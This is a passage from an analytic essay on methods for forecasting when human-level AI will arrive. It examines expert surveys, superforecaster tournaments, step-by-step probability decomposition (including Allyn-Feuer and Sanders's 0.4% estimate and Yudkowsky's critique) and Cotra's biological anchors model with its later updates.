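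The two questions mostly went to different people, but AI Impacts assigned them at random, so a difference between the groups is very unlikely to have produced a gap this large. More likely, most respondents had no settled date in mind and worked one out from whatever the question made them think of. If so, 2047 doesn't measure what AI researchers believe in the way an opinion poll measures how people intend to vote. Averaging 2047 and 2116 wouldn't help, because there is no reason to think the researchers' considered opinion lies halfway between them.

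Both dates have at least moved earlier. Only a year before, the corresponding survey had put HLMI at 2060 and full automation at 2164. A survey AI Impacts published in September 2026 moved HLMI again, to 2042. Sarma and colleagues consider the general shift towards earlier dates a more robust finding than any of the dates. That seems right as a description of opinion, but the shift is weaker evidence about AI, because researchers, forecasters and investors were all reacting to the same few products and their agreement is therefore not independent confirmation.

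Superforecasters have also given inconsistent forecasts. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* compares the tournament forecasts with a questionnaire that participants filled in afterwards. In the questionnaire, the superforecasters' median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.8%. The organisers defined transformative AI as growth of more than 15% in the world economy in a single year, and in the tournament the superforecasters' median probability of growth that fast by 2100 was 3%. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the later date can't have the lower probability. The experts' answers were further apart, at 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100.

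### From next year's score to the arrival date

Having made the most accurate forecasts about AI so far is not enough reason to trust someone's date for human-level AI. Suppose two forecasters both expect the best score on some test to rise from 40% to 55% next year. One expects human-level AI in 2032 because she thinks a system scoring 95% could do almost any job. The other expects it after 2080 because he thinks the test covers only a small part of what jobs involve. If the score reaches 55%, both will have been right about the test, and the result won't help anyone decide which date to believe.

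For the persuasion tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 graded questions with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. This is a rough check because there were so few questions, many of them on other subjects, and the Institute can't rule out that a link between accuracy and risk estimates will emerge.

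There is some reason to think that an advantage in short-range forecasting may carry over to longer periods. Tetlock and colleagues found that accuracy declined faster with time on topics where specialists had no short-range advantage. AI experts had an advantage on the four AI outcomes in the tournament, and they also gave an earlier date for advanced AI, defined in the tournament as a system that could pass a two-hour Turing test and three other trials. Their median was 2046, while the superforecasters' was 2060. This slightly favours the earlier date, but only nine AI experts answered the question, and their advantage on the AI outcomes came from being less wrong about one large surprise.

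Practice won't improve these forecasts much. Armstrong and Sotala, drawing on research into expert judgment, point out that experts do best when they quickly learn whether they were right. Weather forecasters learn this the next day, hundreds of times a year, but someone who predicts when human-level AI will arrive can be right only once and may retire before finding out.

The tournament's next large batch of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Bostrom, who has written about machine intelligence for decades, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will barely favour the superforecasters, by 99 to 91.

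## Forecasting by multiplying the probabilities of steps

AI researchers gave survey dates 69 years apart for two versions of nearly the same event, probably because most of them worked out an answer on the spot. A forecaster can show her working instead. She lists the things that must happen before human-level AI arrives, estimates the chance of each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the results. With three steps, A, B and C:

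P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Forecasters call this decomposition. The equation is a theorem, so it holds for any events, however closely they are connected.

The probability of each step has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded, and ignoring this can change the result a great deal. Suppose a student has a 60% chance of getting into medical school, and 90% of those who get in go on to qualify. Her chance of becoming a doctor is about 54%. If the schools admitted everyone who applied, perhaps only 65% would qualify. Using that figure for the second step would give 39%, which is too low because students who get in have already shown some ability.

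### Ten steps to 2043

In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest that asked, among other things, how likely AGI was by 2043. The judges' probabilities ranged from about 10% to 45%. Two entrants, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, put the chance at 0.4% in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). Allyn-Feuer ran AI products at the drug company GSK. Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in applied physics and a good record in forecasting competitions.

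To meet their standard, AI systems would have to be doing nearly all valuable human work by 2043, at scale, for no more than $25 an hour, including the cost of any robot body. A machine that wrote best-selling books and well-cited scientific papers would not count if it were very expensive to run. Their table is below, with an added column for the running product.

| Step | Chance, given the steps above | Product so far | Main reason |
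|---|---|---|---|
| People invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% | Progress is fast, but easier tasks such as driving have taken decades |
| People find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% | Many skills come only from long practice in the real world |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% | Costs must fall about 100,000-fold |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% | Robots are improving, but the world might need 40 million a year |
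| Companies massively increase production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% | New chip factories take three to five years to build |
| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% | Governments would react to machines that threaten jobs and security |
| AI doesn't itself cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% | Early AGIs might advise people to slow down |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% | Taiwan makes the most advanced AI chips, and China might invade |
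| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.4% | Natural and engineered pandemics each carry a 5% risk of delay |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.4% | Severe depressions come perhaps once in 200 years |

Even if nothing went wrong in the wider world, the five technical steps alone would leave a chance of only about 1%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders illustrate the step about learning with a cook who perfects a soufflé by baking a hundred of them, improving the technique each time. A faster brain wouldn't shorten the baking. People take 20 to 30 years to learn complex jobs, so a machine that learned at the same pace would have to start almost at once to be ready by 2043.

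They worked out the 16% for running costs in more detail than any other number. They estimated that the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second, partly because one study had needed about 1,000 artificial neurons to imitate a single real one. At 2023 prices, renting that much computing power would have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour. They expected a dollar to eventually buy 10 to 100 times as much computing, so the rest of the saving had to come from software that needs much less computing than a brain.

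Nobody knows how much computing power an AGI would need, so one estimate gives a 10% chance to each of ten possible requirements, from 10^16 FLOP per second or less up to 10^25 or more. It also gives a 2% chance to no improvement in chips, 50% to a tenfold improvement, 40% to a hundredfold, 6% to a thousandfold and 2% to anything greater. Of the fifty resulting combinations, those that cost less than $25 an hour have a total probability of about 16%.

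The grid is so coarse that including the five combinations that come out at almost exactly $25 would raise the 16% to about 26%. The estimate of the brain's computing power matters more. Carlsmith's central figure was 10^15 FLOP per second, which a single Nvidia H100 could supply in 2023 for roughly $2.50 an hour. The lowest number in the table therefore depends heavily on a disputed question in neuroscience.

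The 46% for chips and power is also an average. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered seven levels of need, from fewer than 100,000 silicon wafers to more than a billion, and treated them as equally likely. They gave industry a 98% chance of meeting the lowest and less than 1% of meeting the highest.

### The steps since 2023

Less than a fifth of the twenty years has passed. Most of the steps can't be scored yet, but some of the evidence behind them can be checked.

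As a warning, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed 31 predictions of self-driving cars, 27 of which had already proved too optimistic, and noted that the technology had had no effect on taxi jobs. One of them regularly rode in driverless cars run by Cruise, whose owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. But by the spring of 2025 its rival Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in American cities. Waymo's success weakens their best example, though it doesn't contradict them, because they had said that commercial success within the decade wouldn't surprise them. Their radiology example has held up better. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and in 2025 hospitals were still struggling to hire enough of them.

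Robots have become cheap faster than they have become useful. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated that a robot body costing $200,000 would be affordable if it lasted 20,000 hours. In 2024 the Chinese company Unitree began selling a small humanoid robot for about $16,000. But it can't do most manual jobs, and industry estimates put worldwide shipments of humanoids at only about 13,000 in 2025.

For chips, the two men extended a trend in which the computing a dollar buys grew by about 27% a year, which gives a 38-fold increase in fifteen years. Genewein and colleagues' estimate of 1.5-fold growth a year would give an increase of about 440-fold. The rates differ partly because researchers choose different chips and different precisions of arithmetic, but over fifteen years the results differ by a factor of more than ten.

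Investment has grown much faster than they expected. When they wrote, Nvidia was selling about $4 billion of data-centre equipment a quarter, and they considered growth of 50% a year until 2042 to be an aggressive assumption. At that rate, quarterly sales would have reached roughly $16 billion by the middle of 2026. Actual sales reached $89 billion, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). Higher prices account for some of the increase, so the number of wafers has grown less than revenue.

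By late 2026, three of the possible derailments had not happened: a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, a depression, and a pandemic on the scale of 1918. A few years without them should change the probabilities only a little. If the 30% risk from war was spread evenly over the twenty years, a risk of about 25% remains.

This evidence suggests that some of the technical steps deserve higher probabilities than they got in 2023. It can't show that 0.4% was wrong, because events with a 0.4% chance and events with a 10% chance both usually don't happen.

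### How ten likely steps make an unlikely outcome

If ten steps each have an 80% chance, the product is 11%. At 90% each, it is 35%. For the product to reach 50%, each step would need a chance of about 93%, which sounds rash to claim for one uncertain step, let alone ten in a row. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that a framework like theirs is "almost fated to produce low odds".

A low product can be correct. Some outcomes do require many independent events to go the right way, and people tend to overlook how quickly the odds shrink with each one. But the estimate becomes unreliable when the steps have a common cause.

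Take ten steps, each with a 70% chance overall. If they are independent, like ten tosses of ten biased coins, the chance that all succeed is 0.7^10, or 2.8%. Now suppose that the world is either "easy", in which case each step has a 95% chance, or "hard", in which case each has a 45% chance, and that the two are equally likely. Each step still has a 70% chance overall, since that is the average of 95% and 45%. But the chance that all ten succeed is

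0.5 × 0.95^10 + 0.5 × 0.45^10 ≈ 0.30

or 30%, more than ten times as high. Nearly all of it comes from the easy world, where success is more likely than not. In the hard world, the chance of ten successes is about 1 in 3,000.

Multiplying step by step gives the same answer if the forecaster uses the right conditional probabilities. Success at the first step is more common in the easy world, so it is evidence that the world is easy, and the second step becomes more likely:

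P(step 2 | step 1) = (0.5 × 0.95² + 0.5 × 0.45²) / 0.70 ≈ 0.79

Each further success adds to the evidence.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, given success so far | 70% | 79% | 86% | 90% | 93% | 94% | 94% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

After four successes, the forecaster should be about 95% sure that she is in the easy world. If she still writes 70% for the fifth step, she is ignoring what she would have learned from those successes.

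The amount of computing that thinking requires could play this part for human-level AI. If it is small, the machines will be cheap to run, and the world will need fewer chips and power stations. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders partly allowed for this by assuming that running costs had already fallen when they estimated the needs for chips and power. They calculated that machines doing a tenth of the world's work would then need between 300,000 and 30 million wafers, but they spread the probability evenly over a much wider range because training might need up to a billion. If whatever made the machines cheap to run also made them cheap to train, the narrower range would be more appropriate, and their figures for it average about 60%, compared with 46% for the wider range.

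Correctly conditioning on earlier steps can also lower the probability of a later one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought rapid progress towards AGI would make war more likely, since Russia or China might feel threatened by an American lead, so they raised their estimate of the risk of war.

### Trump's six stages

The best-known critic of the method is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s. He calls its misuse the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* sets out his standard example, a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He reasoned that Trump had to survive six stages, from the early free-for-all to a final contest at the party convention, and had at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances together gives about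 1.6%.

By late March 2016, Trump had survived four of the six stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would survive the last two, but prediction-market prices implied 75%. Trump later won enough delegates to avoid a contested convention, so the sixth stage never took place.

Arbital grants that a low estimate may have been reasonable in August 2015, but Silver erred in estimating the later stages. A candidate who has already won four times against expectations is probably stronger than anyone thought, so his chances should rise. Silver certainly knew about conditional probability, but people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than when they live through it.

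People also avoid extreme numbers. In March, a 75% chance of the nomination implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance at the convention. A reader who has learned that experts are overconfident may be reluctant to accept the 90%. If someone writes 90% for ten steps that each deserve 99%, the product is 35% instead of 90%. A sceptic who wants a low answer can also get one by adding more steps.

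Yudkowsky calls this "a doomed methodology" and concludes that nobody should reason this way, but his evidence is too weak to support that. He relies on one forecast that people remember because it failed so publicly. Nobody has collected the low estimates from such chains that turned out to be right, so no good count yet shows that the method gives low answers too often. The fallacy lies in the numbers people choose for the steps, and a forecaster who stops multiplying them still has to reach a probability some other way.

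Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss Silver's mistake and deny repeating it. As a check, they apply the same steps to 2100. With so much more time, learning speed stops mattering, factories can certainly expand, and a war would matter only if it did permanent damage. The product rises to 41%. This is good evidence that their method can produce a high number, but it doesn't test whether their probabilities for 2043 were too low, because they chose both sets of probabilities.

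### Steps nobody needs, and steps counted twice

Multiplying the probabilities of steps underestimates the chance of an outcome if the outcome can happen without one of the steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to set any step they consider unnecessary to 100%. Someone who thinks that AI could transform the world from inside data centres would remove the step about robots, which raises the overall probability from 0.4% to 0.7%. Removing the step about learning as well raises it to 1.7%.

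Where there are several routes to the same step, their probabilities combine by addition, less the overlap:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest three ways machines might learn faster than people. They could practise in simulations, study recordings of people at work, or practise in the real world as many copies that pool what they learn. Having three routes makes success much more likely than having one if the routes are independent, but hardly more likely if they all depend on the same breakthrough. The 40% in the table is their estimate for all such routes together, so they have taken alternatives into account. They say they worded the steps broadly to include them. That is a fair defence of the first step, which any suitable algorithm would satisfy, but a weaker defence of the step about robots.

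When the paper appeared online, one critic asked what the first step's 60% chance referred to, since later steps also seemed to cover whether the algorithms would work in practice. Sanders replied that it was the chance of having algorithms by 2043 that can learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing. That definition makes the overlap worse, because the next two steps, on learning speed and running cost, then partly count the same difficulties again.

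The same critic didn't see why learning speed should be an obstacle. People learn most physical skills from scratch within ten years, and a company could run ten thousand copies of a program at once. Sanders agreed that learning speed wouldn't matter if AGI already existed, but if AGI arrived in 2038, only a few years would be left to train it for almost every job. He also doubted that copies would help much when a machine has to learn from the real world. Companies developing driverless cars had spent billions on fleets and human supervisors because simulated roads weren't realistic enough. He found it hard to imagine ten thousand copies learning to be swimming instructors by practising on children. Still, he was open to a higher probability for this step.

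The critic also thought the estimate for the brain was absurdly high. He argued that if it were the right measure, the language model GPT-3 should have behaved like a brain of about a thousand neurons. Sanders said that he and Allyn-Feuer didn't believe that, or that an AGI would have to simulate neurons precisely. But their ten possible requirements are centred on the brain estimate, so it still has a large effect on the answer.

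Perhaps the deepest objection is that a good result at one step can make up for a poor result at another. Imagine five quantities, each as likely to be above average as below it. The chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32. But if success requires only that their total be above average, the chance is 1 in 2, because a large surplus in one can cover shortfalls in the others. Very efficient software, for example, could make up for a shortage of chips. Sanders replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities, several of them far higher than the unconditional ones. That answers the criticism that they treated the steps as independent, but it doesn't fully answer this objection. Their grid for running costs lets good software compensate for mediocre chips, but the table as a whole still requires success at every step.

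### An empty galaxy

Multiplying single numbers can also mislead for a reason unrelated to the choice of steps. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where all the aliens were. The galaxy has so many stars that even a small chance of intelligent life around each should have produced many civilisations, yet nobody has seen any sign of one. Astronomers often estimate how many civilisations there should be with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the fraction of habitable planets where life begins and the number of years a detectable civilisation lasts.

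Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes largely from using one best guess for each factor. In their simplified first example, nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at a star. Each factor is unknown but equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the best guess for each, 0.1, gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have an expected 100 civilisations, and the chance of finding none would be about 4 in 10^44.

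A computer then drew each factor at random from its range, many times, and the galaxy came out empty 21% of the time.

Both calculations give an average of 100 civilisations, but the actual number could be far from that average. If three of the nine factors are really 0.02, the expected number drops to 0.8, and the chance of an empty galaxy is 45%. By using best guesses, the first calculation in effect treats all nine factors as known exactly.

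For the real Drake equation, Sandberg and colleagues used ranges that reflect current scientific knowledge. Their range for how often life begins is enormous, because chemists don't know how it happens. The average result was 27 million civilisations in the galaxy, but the median was 0.32. They found a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, before taking into account that nobody has detected any aliens. The exact figures depend on how wide they made the ranges. But when they set every factor except the origin of life to the most optimistic estimate in the literature, the chance of being alone in the galaxy was still 41%.

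Replacing each of the ten probabilities with a range centred on it, in the same way, would not on its own raise the 0.4% for AGI by 2043, because the average of a product of independent factors equals the product of their averages. Fermi's question was different because the chance of no success among 100 billion stars depends on the whole range of possible products, not just their average.

Ranges change the answer for AGI when the factors rise and fall together, as in the easy and hard worlds. They also matter when a step requires a quantity to pass some threshold. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had used only single best guesses for running costs, with a requirement of 10^20 FLOP per second and a 38-fold improvement in chips, they would have got about $6,600 an hour. That is far above the $25 threshold, so they might have given the step a probability of 0%. They gave it 16% because they allowed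 for the possibility that both guesses were badly wrong.

### When splitting a question helps

Psychologists have tested whether people estimate a quantity more accurately by splitting it into parts. In the 1970s researchers asked people how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans had used in 1970. Some guessed the total directly, and others estimated components such as the number of families who owned a camera. Later Donald MacGregor and the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong ran similar experiments with 280 people and ten problems. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994) they reported that splitting a question improved accuracy when the answer was a very large and unfamiliar number. For other questions, splitting often made the estimates worse.

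In a 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, MacGregor advised forecasters to use decomposition when they are very unsure of the whole but know something about the parts, and to split the same question in more than one way. Decomposition works largely because errors cancel. If five of ten estimates are 10% too high and five are 10% too low, the product is only about 5% off. But if all ten are 10% too low, the product is about a third of what it should be. MacGregor warned that multiplication is especially sensitive to errors in the same direction. General optimism or pessimism about AI could easily cause such errors in all ten steps.

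These experiments concerned quantities that someone could look up. Estimating the chance of a future event has the further problem that possibilities seem more likely when they are described in detail, as Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed in *Support Theory* (1994). They asked Stanford students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%, which was closer to the true figure of about 92%. But listing causes separately also raised the total for unnatural causes from 32% to 53%, when the true figure was about 8%.

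A list of ten steps draws attention to ten ways to fail. A list of ten promising lines of research would probably push a forecast the other way, because it draws attention to ways to succeed. People are also poor at noticing what a list leaves out. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a list of reasons why a car might fail to start, ending with "all other problems". When they removed several major causes from the list, the share of failures that people attributed to "all other problems" rose from 8% to only 14%, although it should have risen to 47%.

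Multiplying the probabilities of steps is most reliable for something like a space launch, where engineers know which parts have to work and have tested many of them separately. It is poorly suited to human-level AI, because nobody is sure which steps are necessary and many of them depend on the same unknowns. A forecaster who uses the method anyway can at least make one estimate from a list of obstacles and another from a list of routes, and find out why the two differ.

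The method can still show where a disagreement lies, even when the final number deserves little trust. Suppose a reader accepts Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing needed to match the brain. She might then give 95% to cheap running costs and 95% to enough chips and power. If she also thinks robots and faster learning are unnecessary, but keeps the other six numbers in the table, she gets about 20%. That is about fifty times Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure, and above the 10% that they thought readers would find hard to exceed. Dropping the two steps raises the result about fourfold, and her estimate of the computing a human-level machine would need raises it another twelvefold.

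## Forecasting from the computing power a human-level system would need

The amount of computing a mind needs strongly affected Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's result, and some forecasters base their whole forecast on it. They estimate how much computing it would take to train a human-level system, then estimate the year when someone could afford that much.

The best-known forecast of this kind is the biological anchors model by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tried to estimate when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive. She pictured TAI as raising the world economy's growth rate roughly tenfold. She needed four inputs: the compute required to train a transformative system with 2020 algorithms, how fast better algorithms would reduce that requirement, how fast computing would get cheaper, and the most anyone would spend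 on training one system.

### A lifetime, a genome and all of evolution

Nobody had trained such a system, so Cotra estimated the requirement from biology. One of her comparisons, or anchors, is a human lifetime. A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to grow from a baby into a fully productive adult. At Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP per second, the brain performs

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

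in that time. This was only about ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Cotra multiplied it by 1,000, a factor she chose "somewhat arbitrarily", because machines need far more experience than children do. GPT-3, for example, had gone through about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading.

The estimate at the other extreme counts the computing done by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. Animals have had neurons for roughly 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumed that the animals alive at any moment did about as much computing as 10^21 tiny worms at 10,000 FLOP per second each. Multiplying these figures gives 10^41 FLOP. This total leaves out the computing needed to simulate a world for the animals to live in.

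Cotra put most of her trust in a third comparison, with a neural network about the size of a brain. For this she used the formula

training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the computing the network does per second of experience, which Cotra put at about 10^16 FLOP, ten times the brain's figure. D is the number of training examples. H, the effective horizon, is how much experience the network needs to get one useful piece of feedback. A program that predicts the next word finds out almost immediately whether it was right, while one learning to run a company might wait years. Cotra thought H could be anything from a second to several years and called it her biggest source of uncertainty. Her middle estimate of the requirement ranges from about 10^31 FLOP for short horizons to 10^38 for long ones.

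The genome anchor also assumes a long horizon, but a network with far fewer adjustable numbers, about as many as the human genome has bytes (750 million). The idea is that evolution found large brains by searching through compact genomes. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything similar.

### From FLOP to a year

To turn a requirement into a date, take a brain-sized network with a medium horizon of hours to days, and put its requirement at 3 × 10^34 FLOP, the middle of the range for networks. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP. Cotra expected the price to halve about every two and a half years and better algorithms to halve the requirement about every two to three years. She expected the largest training budget to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to about 1% of the American economy. With two and a half years for both halvings, the calculation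 looks like this:

| Year | Largest budget | FLOP per dollar | FLOP the budget buys | FLOP required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^33 |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^29 | 5 × 10^32 |
| 2045 | $440 billion | 1 × 10^20 | 4.5 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^31 |

In 2025 the requirement is twenty million times what the budget buys. The two figures meet in 2044. The same schedule gives a date for every anchor:

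| Anchor | Cotra's weight | Typical requirement (FLOP) | Affordable in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 5% | 10^27 | 2025 |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 20% | 10^31 | 2035 |
| Genome | 10% | 10^33 | 2040 |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2044 |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 15% | 10^38 | 2058 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2070 |
| None of these is enough | 10% | higher still | not this century |

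Cotra's own calculation treats each anchor as a broad probability distribution rather than a single number. She also ruled out any requirement below AlphaStar's training compute and lowered the probability of requirements up to 10,000 times higher. She reasoned that if a few million dollars could buy a transformative system, some company would probably have trained one already. In *Biological Anchors* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander gives her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

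### What the weights do

The typical requirements in the table differ by a factor of 10^14, and Matthew Barnett notes in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* that the full distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. Someone who trusted only the short-horizon network would expect transformative AI around 2035, or around 2058 if they trusted only the long-horizon one. Cotra chose the weights by judgment and said they depend on intuitions that may vary between people.

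The dates are much closer together than the requirements because the supply of computing grows exponentially. On this schedule, a thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by about eight years, or twelve once the budget has stopped doubling. Alexander notes that keeping only the medium-horizon network anchor barely changes Cotra's median, since the anchors with lower and higher requirements roughly cancel. This supports her median only if the medium-horizon network is the right central estimate.

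Sarma and colleagues warn that modest changes to the biological estimates can shift the forecast by decades. Carlsmith's range for the brain is wide enough to cause such a shift. A larger network takes more computing to run and also needs more examples, so training a network ten times as large takes roughly sixty times as much computing.

### Yudkowsky's objection

These calculations estimate when somebody could afford a certain amount of computing. They also estimate when transformative AI could arrive only if that amount would be enough to build it, and Sarma and colleagues say that modellers have assumed this without demonstrating it.

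Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argues that forecasters cannot date the arrival of human-level AI from estimates of the computing it would need. In his view, the date depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing they would need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a graph of the available computing but almost no information about how much would be needed. He compares this to his joke law that the minimum IQ required to destroy the Earth falls by one point every eighteen months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to date the end of the world without knowing today's minimum.

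He doesn't think the brain is a good guide to how much computing power a human-level system would need. Brains use roughly half a million times as much energy as physics requires for their computing, and evolution has had little time to refine general intelligence. Builders might therefore need far less computing power than a brain uses if they understood minds well, or vastly more if they understood them badly.

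Yudkowsky cites Moravec as an example of biology-based forecasting failing. Moravec estimated in 1988 that matching the brain would take 10 trillion calculations per second. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, and human-level AI did not follow. But readers who went back to Moravec's book found that he had expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. He put human equivalence about forty years away, around 2028. That date hasn't passed, so the example doesn't show that biology-based forecasting has failed.

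In the discussion below Yudkowsky's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman defended the emphasis on computing. He wrote that computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human effort going into AI has grown by only a few. He argued that, on plausible estimates, hardware accounts for more of the progress and so deserves the most attention in a forecast. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI, replied that even a constant number of researchers steadily produces better algorithms. She asked whether any amount of computing power would let a chatbot from the 1960s compete with GPT-3.

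Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had advised Cotra, offered some evidence from chess. With modern software, someone could have won the 1995 computer championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. With modern hardware and the old software, the same computing power would have cost less than a thousandth as much. Hardware was therefore much more important for reaching the standard of 1995, but software was more important for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old programs hardly improve when given that much more computing power.

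Cotra's calculation makes sense if human-level AI is like chess in 1995, so that existing methods could reach it with more hardware. If it is like chess in 2015, computing power could pass every anchor in the table without human-level AI arriving. Shulman has good reason to put the most modelling effort into computing power, since it is the input with the best data, but having the best data doesn't mean it will decide the date.

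### Limits instead of a date

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, had defended the model two weeks before Yudkowsky's essay appeared. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but still found the model useful for setting limits on the date.

The anchors that require the most computing constrain very late forecasts, whichever of the smaller anchors is right. If people could afford, by about 2070, as much computing as evolution used, then someone who expects transformative AI to take centuries has to explain why even that wouldn't be enough. In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky reads the model's results as about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2055 and 80% by 2100, but his own estimates are 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

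The late limit depends on the assumption that computing keeps getting cheaper. To reach evolution's total by 2070, the price must halve twenty times, a millionfold reduction, and chipmakers are already running into physical limits. A pseudonymous blogger, Nostalgebraist, complained that the model largely repackaged this assumption, since steady exponential growth will eventually pass any threshold.

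The early limit has held up less well, since Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

### The inputs after six years

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040. One reason was that AI able to automate AI research might be enough to transform the world, and developers could probably train such AI with short horizons.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by Alexander, compares the other inputs to Cotra's model with what had happened by then. It does the same for the model's 2023 successor, written by Tom Davidson and published by Open Philanthropy, which also accounts for the help that AI gives to AI researchers. Both forecasters came close on spending and the price of computing, even though the huge investment in data centres had barely begun when Cotra wrote. They were far off on algorithms: they expected the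 computing needed for a given result to fall by a factor of about 1.3 a year, and the actual factor was about 3.

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other input. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the training compute needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress because researchers can't directly improve their efficiency at a task that no machine has yet done. But efficiency gains in matching an old result on a fairly easy task turned out to be a poor guide to progress at the frontier, where more was left to improve.

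Alexander puts the combined growth from money, hardware and algorithms at 10.7-fold a year, when the models had assumed 3.6-fold. To see what this does, start from GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The medium-horizon requirement is 10^11 times as much. At 3.6-fold a year, closing that gap takes about twenty years, until 2040. At 10.7-fold it takes less than eleven, until 2031. (Spending can't keep growing at recent rates for long, so a full calculation would give a somewhat later date.)

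Sarma and colleagues report that putting updated trends into models of this type moves the central date from about 2040 to about 2030. They cite John Crox, who reran Davidson's model in 2025, but the trends account for only part of the shift he found. Observed growth alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. The rest came from his estimate that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which he admitted was hard to ground in evidence. From this he inferred that full automation would take about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, rather than the 10^36 Davidson had assumed. With both changes, the model gave late 2028. Crox's scenarios ranged from 2026 to 2035, with an average of 2030.

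### A right formula with wrong numbers

A formula can be correct even when its inputs are wrong. A navigator who divides the remaining distance by the wrong speed gets the wrong arrival time, but the same calculation with the correct speed gives the right one.

Some evidence suggests that Cotra's formula was sensible. Much of the progress since 2020 has come from more computing power, and researchers can express most of the rest as a gain in efficiency. Yudkowsky had expected people to find a different way of building AI before the existing one succeeded, but Alexander argues that no change that drastic had happened by early 2026. Yudkowsky was still right to expect earlier dates than Cotra's.

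Observed trends can correct Cotra's estimate of the rate of progress, but the amount of computing power required remains a guess. Alexander finds it encouraging that the rerun's date of 2030 matches what forecasters now believe, but those forecasters have been watching the same trends, and some of them use the same framework. Kokotajlo, for instance, has long defended the framework while doubting that it should give so much weight to a brain-sized network. Such forecasters keep the framework's structure but replace its biological estimate of the requirement with their own judgment.

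The systems built since 2020 provide some evidence about the distance. Alexander thinks they rule out the short-horizon anchor, because AI can already do tasks that take people seconds or hours and yet isn't AGI. But this seems to confuse the length of the tasks a system can do with Cotra's H, which is the experience the system needs for each piece of feedback during training. Language models get most of their training by predicting the next word, which has about the shortest horizon possible, and they now complete tasks that take people hours. If anything, that favours the short-horizon anchor and an earlier date, although developers increasingly add training on longer tasks.

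### Variables that nobody listed

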